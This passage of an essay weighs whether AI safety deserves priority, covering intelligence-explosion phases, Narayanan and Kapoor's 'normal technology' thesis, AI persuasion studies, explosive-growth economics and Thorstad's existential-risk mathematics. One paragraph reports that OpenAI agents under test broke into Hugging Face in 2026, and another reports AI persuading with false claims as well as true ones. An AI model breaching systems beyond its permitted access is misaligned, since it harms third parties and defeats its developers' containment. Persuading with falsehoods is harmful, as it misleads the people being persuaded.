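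This is why Ord's result is less reassuring than it sounds. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to almost nothing. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and better methods for the main stage of training take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but the gains from that would probably soon run out. He expects that an explosion, if one happened, could go through these phases:

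1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence doesn't determine whether the plateau is just above the human level or far beyond it. An explosion would also be hard to judge from the inside. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many people would think it was heading for infinity. If the pattern continued for a year, ability would multiply about 310-fold, but it would not be on course for a singularity. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle what will happen later, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that even a tenfold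 speed-up without an explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### A prediction about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think some important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance or human unpredictability limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to the limit. They make testable predictions about two of these tasks. For forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They add that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

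*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes these predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

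The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 56 leading competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's ratings more than the humans did, shifting them about 13 points compared with the control group.

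| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved ratings | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Leading debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, these debaters moved ratings by 9.7 points, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

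The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

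The tie partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since it suggests that the debaters' individual messages were about as persuasive as the AI's. But they had also argued that human slowness matters in very few real tasks, and here it seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. An AI system used in the real world would not need to type at human speed.

The experiments don't quite test their prediction, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interests. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar evidence from an earlier study,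 which asked people to give up a £20 bonus. They argued that people often donate to charity willingly, so such donations are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, while the prediction was about teams with tools. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The strict prediction is therefore still open, but the reason behind it, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, looks much weaker.

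Forecasting suits their argument better, because some events are partly random. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an election were truly a 60–40 contest, even a perfect forecaster would expect to score (0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%.

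ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for probabilities on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. It projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. The models tested are now a year old, but a tie would still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better. Many of the questions also fall outside geopolitics, including those on economic data. A direct test would need hundreds of geopolitical questions, since a lucky forecaster can easily beat a better one on a few elections.

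### What mathematics adds, and what would settle the matter

Mathematics has much less irreducible error, and AI has improved at it very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

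A perfect score can't show that AI has surpassed human mathematicians, because people wrote the problems and knew the answers, and no score could exceed 100%. New results are better evidence. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open question about how much faster quantum computers can be. If results like this hold up and keep coming, it will be very hard to argue for a human ceiling in mathematics, though they would not rule one out in fields where answers are harder to check.

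To find a ceiling near the human level, researchers would need tests with plenty of room above the best human score. They would have to see AI level off close to that score in many unrelated fields, even as developers added computing power and tried new methods. A plateau in one field, or with one type of model, could instead come from poor data or a flawed algorithm.

The opposite result would be AI that regularly beat whole organisations. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Nobody can stage that contest, but researchers could run another test that Genewein and colleagues consider, checking in each field whether adding people to an AI system still improves its work. In chess it barely does. If that also became true of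 drug discovery, engineering and diplomacy, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI alone with people who use AI would no longer favour the people. If mixed teams kept beating AI alone in most fields while computing power grew another thousandfold, the case for a ceiling, or at least for a lasting human contribution, would be much stronger.

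## Whether more capable AI would transform the world

Machines could surpass people at most kinds of thinking and still change the world slowly. Premise 3 is that machines this capable would change the world as much as the arrival of farming or industry did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, and some economists think the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. Others have models in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

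### AI as normal technology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. They claim that AI will change society through the same process as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can stay in control of it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides this process into four stages.

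| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Being able to do a task is not the same as doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
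| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. A language model can pass the bar exam, but practising law involves different work from answering exam questions. A firm that wanted AI to draft its briefs would need a product that very rarely invents court cases, and lawyers who know when to check it.

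Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. Early factories had one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced it with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI models won't reorganise a hospital or a law firm, just as better generators could not have reorganised a factory.

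Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan makes a similar point about work in his slides. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so usage may be much higher now.

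The guide also clarifies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore don't count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. A common misreading is that they expect AI to stop improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power matters more than intelligence also bears on how fast AI could transform the world, because an AI system's power depends partly on what people let it control. A brilliant medical AI can't prescribe drugs until the law allows it, and rewriting its own code wouldn't change the law. In a long reply to the essay, Scott Alexander expressed surprise that it hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is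 more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

They advise policymakers to aim for resilience, the ability to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they think this would concentrate power and make shocks more sudden. They also want governments to help AI spread and to invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as training, open data and energy supply. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

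Some of the disagreement is about the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word is wrong if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan himself predicts that most future work will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it, and compares this to how the Industrial Revolution redefined work. This prediction brings him close to accepting premise 3, which doesn't set a deadline.

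Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, has a more serious problem. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the slowness of customers and regulators did not protect Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent that can reach the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better containment is a kind of control they favour. But the limits on an AI system's power then depend on how good its developer's security is.

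The guide calls the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". A company might give AI systems control of its money and servers to keep up with its rivals, which would remove some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Their prediction is therefore more likely to hold if people follow their advice, and someone who fears AI could treat much of that advice as safety work.

### When machines can do all the work

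Economists call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% in a year, which is about ten times the usual rate and would double the economy in less than three years. In 2021, Tom Davidson made a detailed case that this could happen, assuming that AI would let capital, such as computers and robots, do the work of people. Investment could then produce more workers as well as more machines. This would restore the feedback loop that he thinks sped up growth until about 1900, in which more resources led to more ideas and more ideas led to more resources. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI.

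Erdil and Besiroglu, who also assume that AI can flexibly replace human workers, give three arguments for explosive growth:

1. **Increasing returns.** Twice as many workers and machines should produce about twice as much with existing ideas. Some of the extra workers will also have new ideas, so output more than doubles. Ideas get harder to find, but using an estimate of how much harder, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the workers and machines raised output by only a little over 60%.
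2. **Cheap copies.** Even without new ideas, the number of AI workers could grow very fast. From one estimate of the brain's computing power, they calculate that an AI worker equal to a person would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year.
3. **A one-off jump.** Automating most tasks within a few years could raise output so much that growth would be explosive for a while, even if it later slowed down.

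The second calculation depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to match a brain. If it takes ten times as much as assumed, each AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that computing should get much cheaper before anyone builds such systems, but they leave out the cost of robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections. They think regulation is one of the better ones, but that it is still unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, for example, England tried to keep its industrial technology by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this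 century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that figure, because it relies on economic models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a new battery material, with 90 days of calculation and design and 10 days of laboratory tests. If AI makes the calculation and design instantaneous but the tests take as long as before, the whole process takes 10 days:

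100 ÷ 10 = 10 times faster

If a process takes 90 days of calculations and ten days of tests, an AI that does the calculations instantly makes it ten times faster. Improving the AI's calculations further can't speed it up any more. But if machines also cut the tests to one day, the process becomes 100 times faster, and if they cut them to an hour, it becomes 2,400 times faster. Speeding up the last tenth of the work therefore matters more than speeding up all the rest. Automating the tests isn't always enough, since a robot that still needs ten days to run them reduces wages without saving any time.

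Erdil and Besiroglu get a larger gain from partial automation because they assume workers and equipment can move to other tasks. In one of their examples, AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and the people who did them move to the other 10%. Each remaining task then gets ten times as many people and machines. If each task is also done ten times faster, output rises by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100. Over a decade, that would be growth of about 58% a year. But a lawyer can't quickly become a nurse, and ten times as many technicians can't finish a ten-day test in one day.

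Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Their key assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. They set it at 0.3, so every task is essential. If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, then:

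new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| What AI can do without limit | Share of GDP | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The small gains depend partly on the assumption that nothing else changes. If all the people and equipment that AI replaced in cognitive work could move to other tasks, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, the 19% would become about 78%.

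Jones and Tonetti's full model lets automation spread over time and speed up research as well as production. In the slow version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

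These results are preliminary. They also depend on asking ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines did in different years, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. But people who accept this explanation can still disagree about when AI will remove the weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Both sides agree that growth could explode once machines can do everything.

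### Ten years of today's AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu has one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, assumes that AI's benefits come from doing particular tasks more cheaply. The gain in productivity is then roughly:

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, he expects companies to be able to use AI profitably for only about 5% of tasks in that time, which implies an average cost saving of about 13% on those tasks. His formula multiplies these two numbers, so it can also give large gains. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be 25%.

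Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's figures and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. The estimates depend heavily on which studies of AI an economist starts from. Neither is much evidence for or against premise 3, which concerns machines as capable as people, and a sum of cost savings leaves out any new science such machines might produce.

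### The evidence from 2026

AI should show large effects first in software, because programs are easy to test and the people who build AI are programmers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) brings together much of the recent evidence.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | The company's own count |
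| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | About four times higher with AI | Self-reported |
| Productivity of technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4 to 2 times higher with AI | Self-reported |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | The company's own figure |
| Executives who saw no effect on their firm's productivity or jobs over three years | Nine in ten of more than 5,000 | Self-reported |

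The amount of code has risen more than people's estimates of their own productivity, and most executives have noticed no change. Weak links would produce this pattern, since writing code is only one part of making a useful product, but the start of a much larger change might look the same. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups, and none of them measures finished work of a known quality. People can also be wrong about their own productivity. A controlled study in 2025 found that the AI tools of the time made experienced programmers less productive.

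Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. In their model, progress does so if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how strongly research effort improves algorithms, which they set at 1. The second is how strongly better algorithms raise AI's ability, which they put at about 6.5. The third, which is unknown, is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

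1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which means x > 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold between the two releases, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that when AI speeds up human tasks, research output tends to rise by less, because labour accounts for only a fraction of research tasks. They conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

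The margin depends on uncertain estimates. Setting the first number at 1 assumes that algorithms and research effort both improve threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% from Anthropic's staff. But if the real gain in productivity was only twofold, the staff figure falls to about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. AI companies publish too little for outsiders to know which figures are right.

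Even if AI research started to accelerate by itself, the rest of the economy might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most work requires. Narrow capabilities could improve rapidly while broad ones hardly changed. Politics could also slow or prevent a transformation. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

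### What slow change would do to the argument from scale

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed, AI might take 50 years to transform the world instead of ten. The delay would weaken the argument based on the interests of people alive today much more than the longtermist argument. It would also give researchers and regulators time to learn from smaller failures, so someone who accepted the whole argument for prioritising AI safety might reasonably spend the next dollar on a more urgent problem.

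But AI could become dangerous quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may even make the risks arrive sooner. Because an economy needs all its essential tasks to go well, an attacker has to break only one. AI that was superhuman at programming but bad at everything else might do little for growth, yet somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The danger of nuclear weapons likewise has little to do with their contribution to GDP.

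A permanently modest effect would weaken the argument much more. If AI spread through the economy for decades, became as capable as people and still changed the world no more than the internet has, premise 3 would be false. There would be little reason to expect AI to compress a century of science into a decade, or to run a society for millions of years. Some dangers would remain, such as an engineered virus, but the case for prioritising AI safety over biosecurity or nuclear policy could no longer rest on AI's long-run scale.

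A few decades of little change would not establish that the effect was permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, the next 75 years look the same whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

Economic growth is a better test of the fastest forecasts than benchmark scores, which can't settle the dispute because both sides can accept that they will keep rising. Growth of still around 2% in the early 2030s would rule out Jones and Tonetti's fast version but be consistent with their slow one.

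Researchers could learn more by timing whole processes, such as taking a drug from idea to approval. If the cost of AI's thinking fell a hundredfold and drugs still took as long to reach patients, something else would be the bottleneck. If the total time kept falling as AI took over trials and manufacturing too, the bottlenecks would be disappearing.

Measuring the delay between an ability and its effects would also help. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that crossing such a threshold would put much more strain on their claims about non-technical barriers. If agents became good enough to do most accounting, for instance, economists could record how long audit costs took to fall. Delays of decades would support Narayanan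 and Kapoor's view, while delays that shrank from one field to the next would count against it.

To track AI's effect on AI research, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running their own models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. If the gain passed 15% per point while the rest of the economy hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that AI spreads slowly, but developers might have far more powerful systems before most organisations had adapted to the current ones.

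## Whether action today can change the far future

Even if AI transforms the world, people today may have no way to influence its long-run effects. Premise 6 is that work now can alter the odds, and premise 4 is that the change could last. Some critics of both premises accept nearly everything else in the longtermist case, including the rule of maximising expected value. David Thorstad argues that longtermists have miscalculated. The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how quickly the effects of an action fade, and others doubt that anyone can tell whether those effects will be good or bad.

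### Three mistakes in the sums

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) assumes that future people count as much as present ones and that adding happy lives makes the world better. For simplicity, it treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

The first mistake is to use cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a long period, instead of the risk in each century. The two are related by a formula:

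cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − risk per century)^(number of centuries)

Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a risk reduction of one in 100 million. Thorstad points out that this treats the reduction as a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even that small a chance would require a risk per century of about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). If this century's risk is 20%, it would have to fall more than 100,000-fold, and every later generation would have to keep it that low, which people today can't make them do.

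This objection assumes that the risk would otherwise stay high. If the risk were going to fall to almost nothing after this century anyway, a small reduction now would raise the chance of surviving the whole billion years by nearly as much as Bostrom supposed.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers a project does nothing about. Preventing a pandemic in 2080 doesn't save a billion years of human life if a war kills everyone in 2150. Thorstad shows how much this matters by reworking a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its starting level, in a world where humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion. They estimated the starting risk in three ways.

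| Biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | If the total risk is 20% every century | If the programme also works only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

If biological risk this century is 2%, cutting it by 1% of its level lowers the century's total risk by 0.0002. At a constant total risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, and each contains 10¹² years of life. The $250 billion programme therefore adds 0.0002 × 5 × 10¹², or a billion years of life, at $250 each. The best global health charities add a year for about $100, so the programme costs more per year of life in every row of the last column. These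 costs depend on the guess that $250 billion buys only a 1% reduction. If it bought a 10% reduction, every cost would be a tenth as high.

The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now, and in many rich countries the number is well below two. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even if nothing causes human extinction, compared with 50 million billion in MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth.

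Some people expect the decline in birth rates to reverse, either because some groups still have large families or because technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in those groups, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. Still, projecting a trend of about 60 years over many centuries is uncertain, and he accepts that the projection could be wrong.

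Under the low projection, with 30 billion people still to come, AI safety spending still compares well with bednets but loses its enormous lead over other causes. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $100 of this spending lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. That would save 0.03 lives in expectation, slightly more than the 0.025 that $100 of bednets saves. Digital minds could restore the lead, since their makers could program them to multiply. Thorstad notes that anyone who values digital minds may then have reason to put those minds' safety ahead of that of human populations.

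### How a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

Thorstad's related paper, *High risk, low reward*, argues that the high risk longtermists often attribute to this century tends to undermine their case. Its simplest model gives every century of human life the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives the current century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting from the start of that century.

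If *r* is 20%, that is five centuries. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and leaving all later risks alone, gives:

0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries

A two-percentage-point cut in the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human survival. If the risk were only 2% per century, removing it for this century would also be a two-point cut, but it would be worth 0.02 × 50 = 1 century. The gain is ten times larger because humanity, if it survived this century, could expect to last ten times as long.

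More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, instead of only this one, is worth about 0.56 centuries. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting only this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries.

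Even a tenth of a century amounts to 100 billion years of life if ten billion people are alive. If $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, it adds about 50 million years of life at $20 each, a fifth of what the best health charities spend per year of life added. Under Thorstad's model, there can therefore still be a strong case for safety work, but the model doesn't support the claim that such work is astronomically better than everything else unless the risk later falls.

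### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Survivors can then expect about 10,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by two percentage points adds 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 expected centuries. That is 2,000 times more than the same cut would add if the risk stayed at 20% every century.

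The next table shows how the value of the cut, in centuries of human life, depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
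| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both conditions matter. After 50 centuries at a 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly not have survived to benefit from the safety, however complete it was. The lowest level of risk would also be very hard to reach. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters alone at about one in 10,000 this century, so human-made dangers would have to almost vanish.

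*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds each too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a united whole. But a government that cares about only 5% of the world's people would have just 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared about everyone, while the risk has to fall 2,000-fold. Another is space settlement, which would protect people from asteroids but do much less against an engineered disease that travellers could carry or an AI system that could follow them.

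The best of the three comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society should spend a growing share of its income on safety. In his model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on protection that benefits everyone.

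Longtermists can reply that they don't need to show that the risk will fall, only that it might. Someone who gives a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20% and a 1% chance to the one-century time of perils should value the two-point cut at:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200 ≈ 2.1 centuries

That is about 20 times the value in a world of constant risk. The same reply works against the other corrections. If a future of 10²⁴ people needs two further conditions that each have a 10% chance, the expected number is still 10²². The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats one pessimistic model as certain. But in the constant-risk example, about 95% of the value comes from a scenario that the person thinks is 99% likely to be false.

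### Whether safe AI would end the danger

In his paper, Thorstad sets aside the argument for the time of perils that matters most for AI safety, because he considers it too large a subject. Bostrom and others have suggested that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. AI safety work would then remove one of this century's largest risks and, unlike work on pandemics or nuclear war, also produce the tool that removes the rest.

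An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is safe in one sense, but it will help design a deadlier virus if the owner wants one. For the danger to end, somebody must also use AI to stop everybody else from causing a catastrophe, and this must keep working for thousands of centuries.

A dominant institution might be able to keep civilisation safe over the long run. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account of lock-in gives some reason to think AI could keep such an institution stable for millions of years, but they assume that it already has uncontested power. Rule by an institution with bad values could itself be an existential catastrophe. The alternative is a world with many powers in which AI always helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody knows whether that would hold for germs or for weapons that don't exist yet, and a century of technological progress in a decade would bring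 many new weapons.

The claim is therefore possible but far from established. It also gives a reason not to slow AI down, because if only AI can end the time of perils, delay prolongs it. In the table, a second century at 20% risk reduces the value of safety work by a fifth. A ten-year delay would reduce it much less, and could easily be worthwhile if it made AI more likely to be safe.

### How quickly the effects of an action fade

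Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts with the worry that the far future may be so unpredictable that near-term effects should decide what people do. He thinks the main obstacle is ignorance. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome of every action could write a book telling leaders exactly what to do, with enough new science and correct predictions to convince them. Ordinary people might have equally powerful options but be unable to recognise them.

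Most plans to improve the far future aim to put the world in a better state that then lasts. Tarsney says their value depends on four things, which a law requiring AI developers to test for hidden goals can illustrate:

- **Importance:** The world has to be much better with the law than without it.
- **Tractability:** A campaign has to make the law noticeably more likely.
- **Persistence:** Later governments must not repeal it.
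- **Persistence of the alternative:** Without the campaign, the world would have to stay without such a law. If parliament would have passed it three years later anyway, the campaign made only three years' difference.

Preventing extinction does well on the last of these, because extinction is permanent. It does less well on persistence, because a later disaster could kill the people an earlier effort saved.

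Tarsney's main model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on existential risk raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount, *p*, after which people start to settle other stars. Its value is:

*p* × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by time *t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

The integral adds up value over all later years. The factor e^(−*rt*) is the chance that, by year *t*, no event has wiped out the difference the work made, and *r* is the yearly rate of such events, for example a later extinction.

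To get a deliberately low value for *p*, Tarsney supposes that humanity would raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He also assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people.

According to Thorstad, work on existential risk comes out ahead with these numbers if *r* is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.34% a century. Thorstad thinks the assumed settlement speed is unrealistic. If colonists need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving five light years to the next, the risk must be below about 0.145% a century. If nobody ever leaves the Earth, the yearly risk must be below roughly one in 80 million with the same inputs.

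The results are so sensitive because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Within the Milky Way, halving *r* makes the future about 16 times more valuable. The results also depend on the estimate of *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies a reduction in risk about 500,000 times larger for the same money, though over a century instead of a thousand years.

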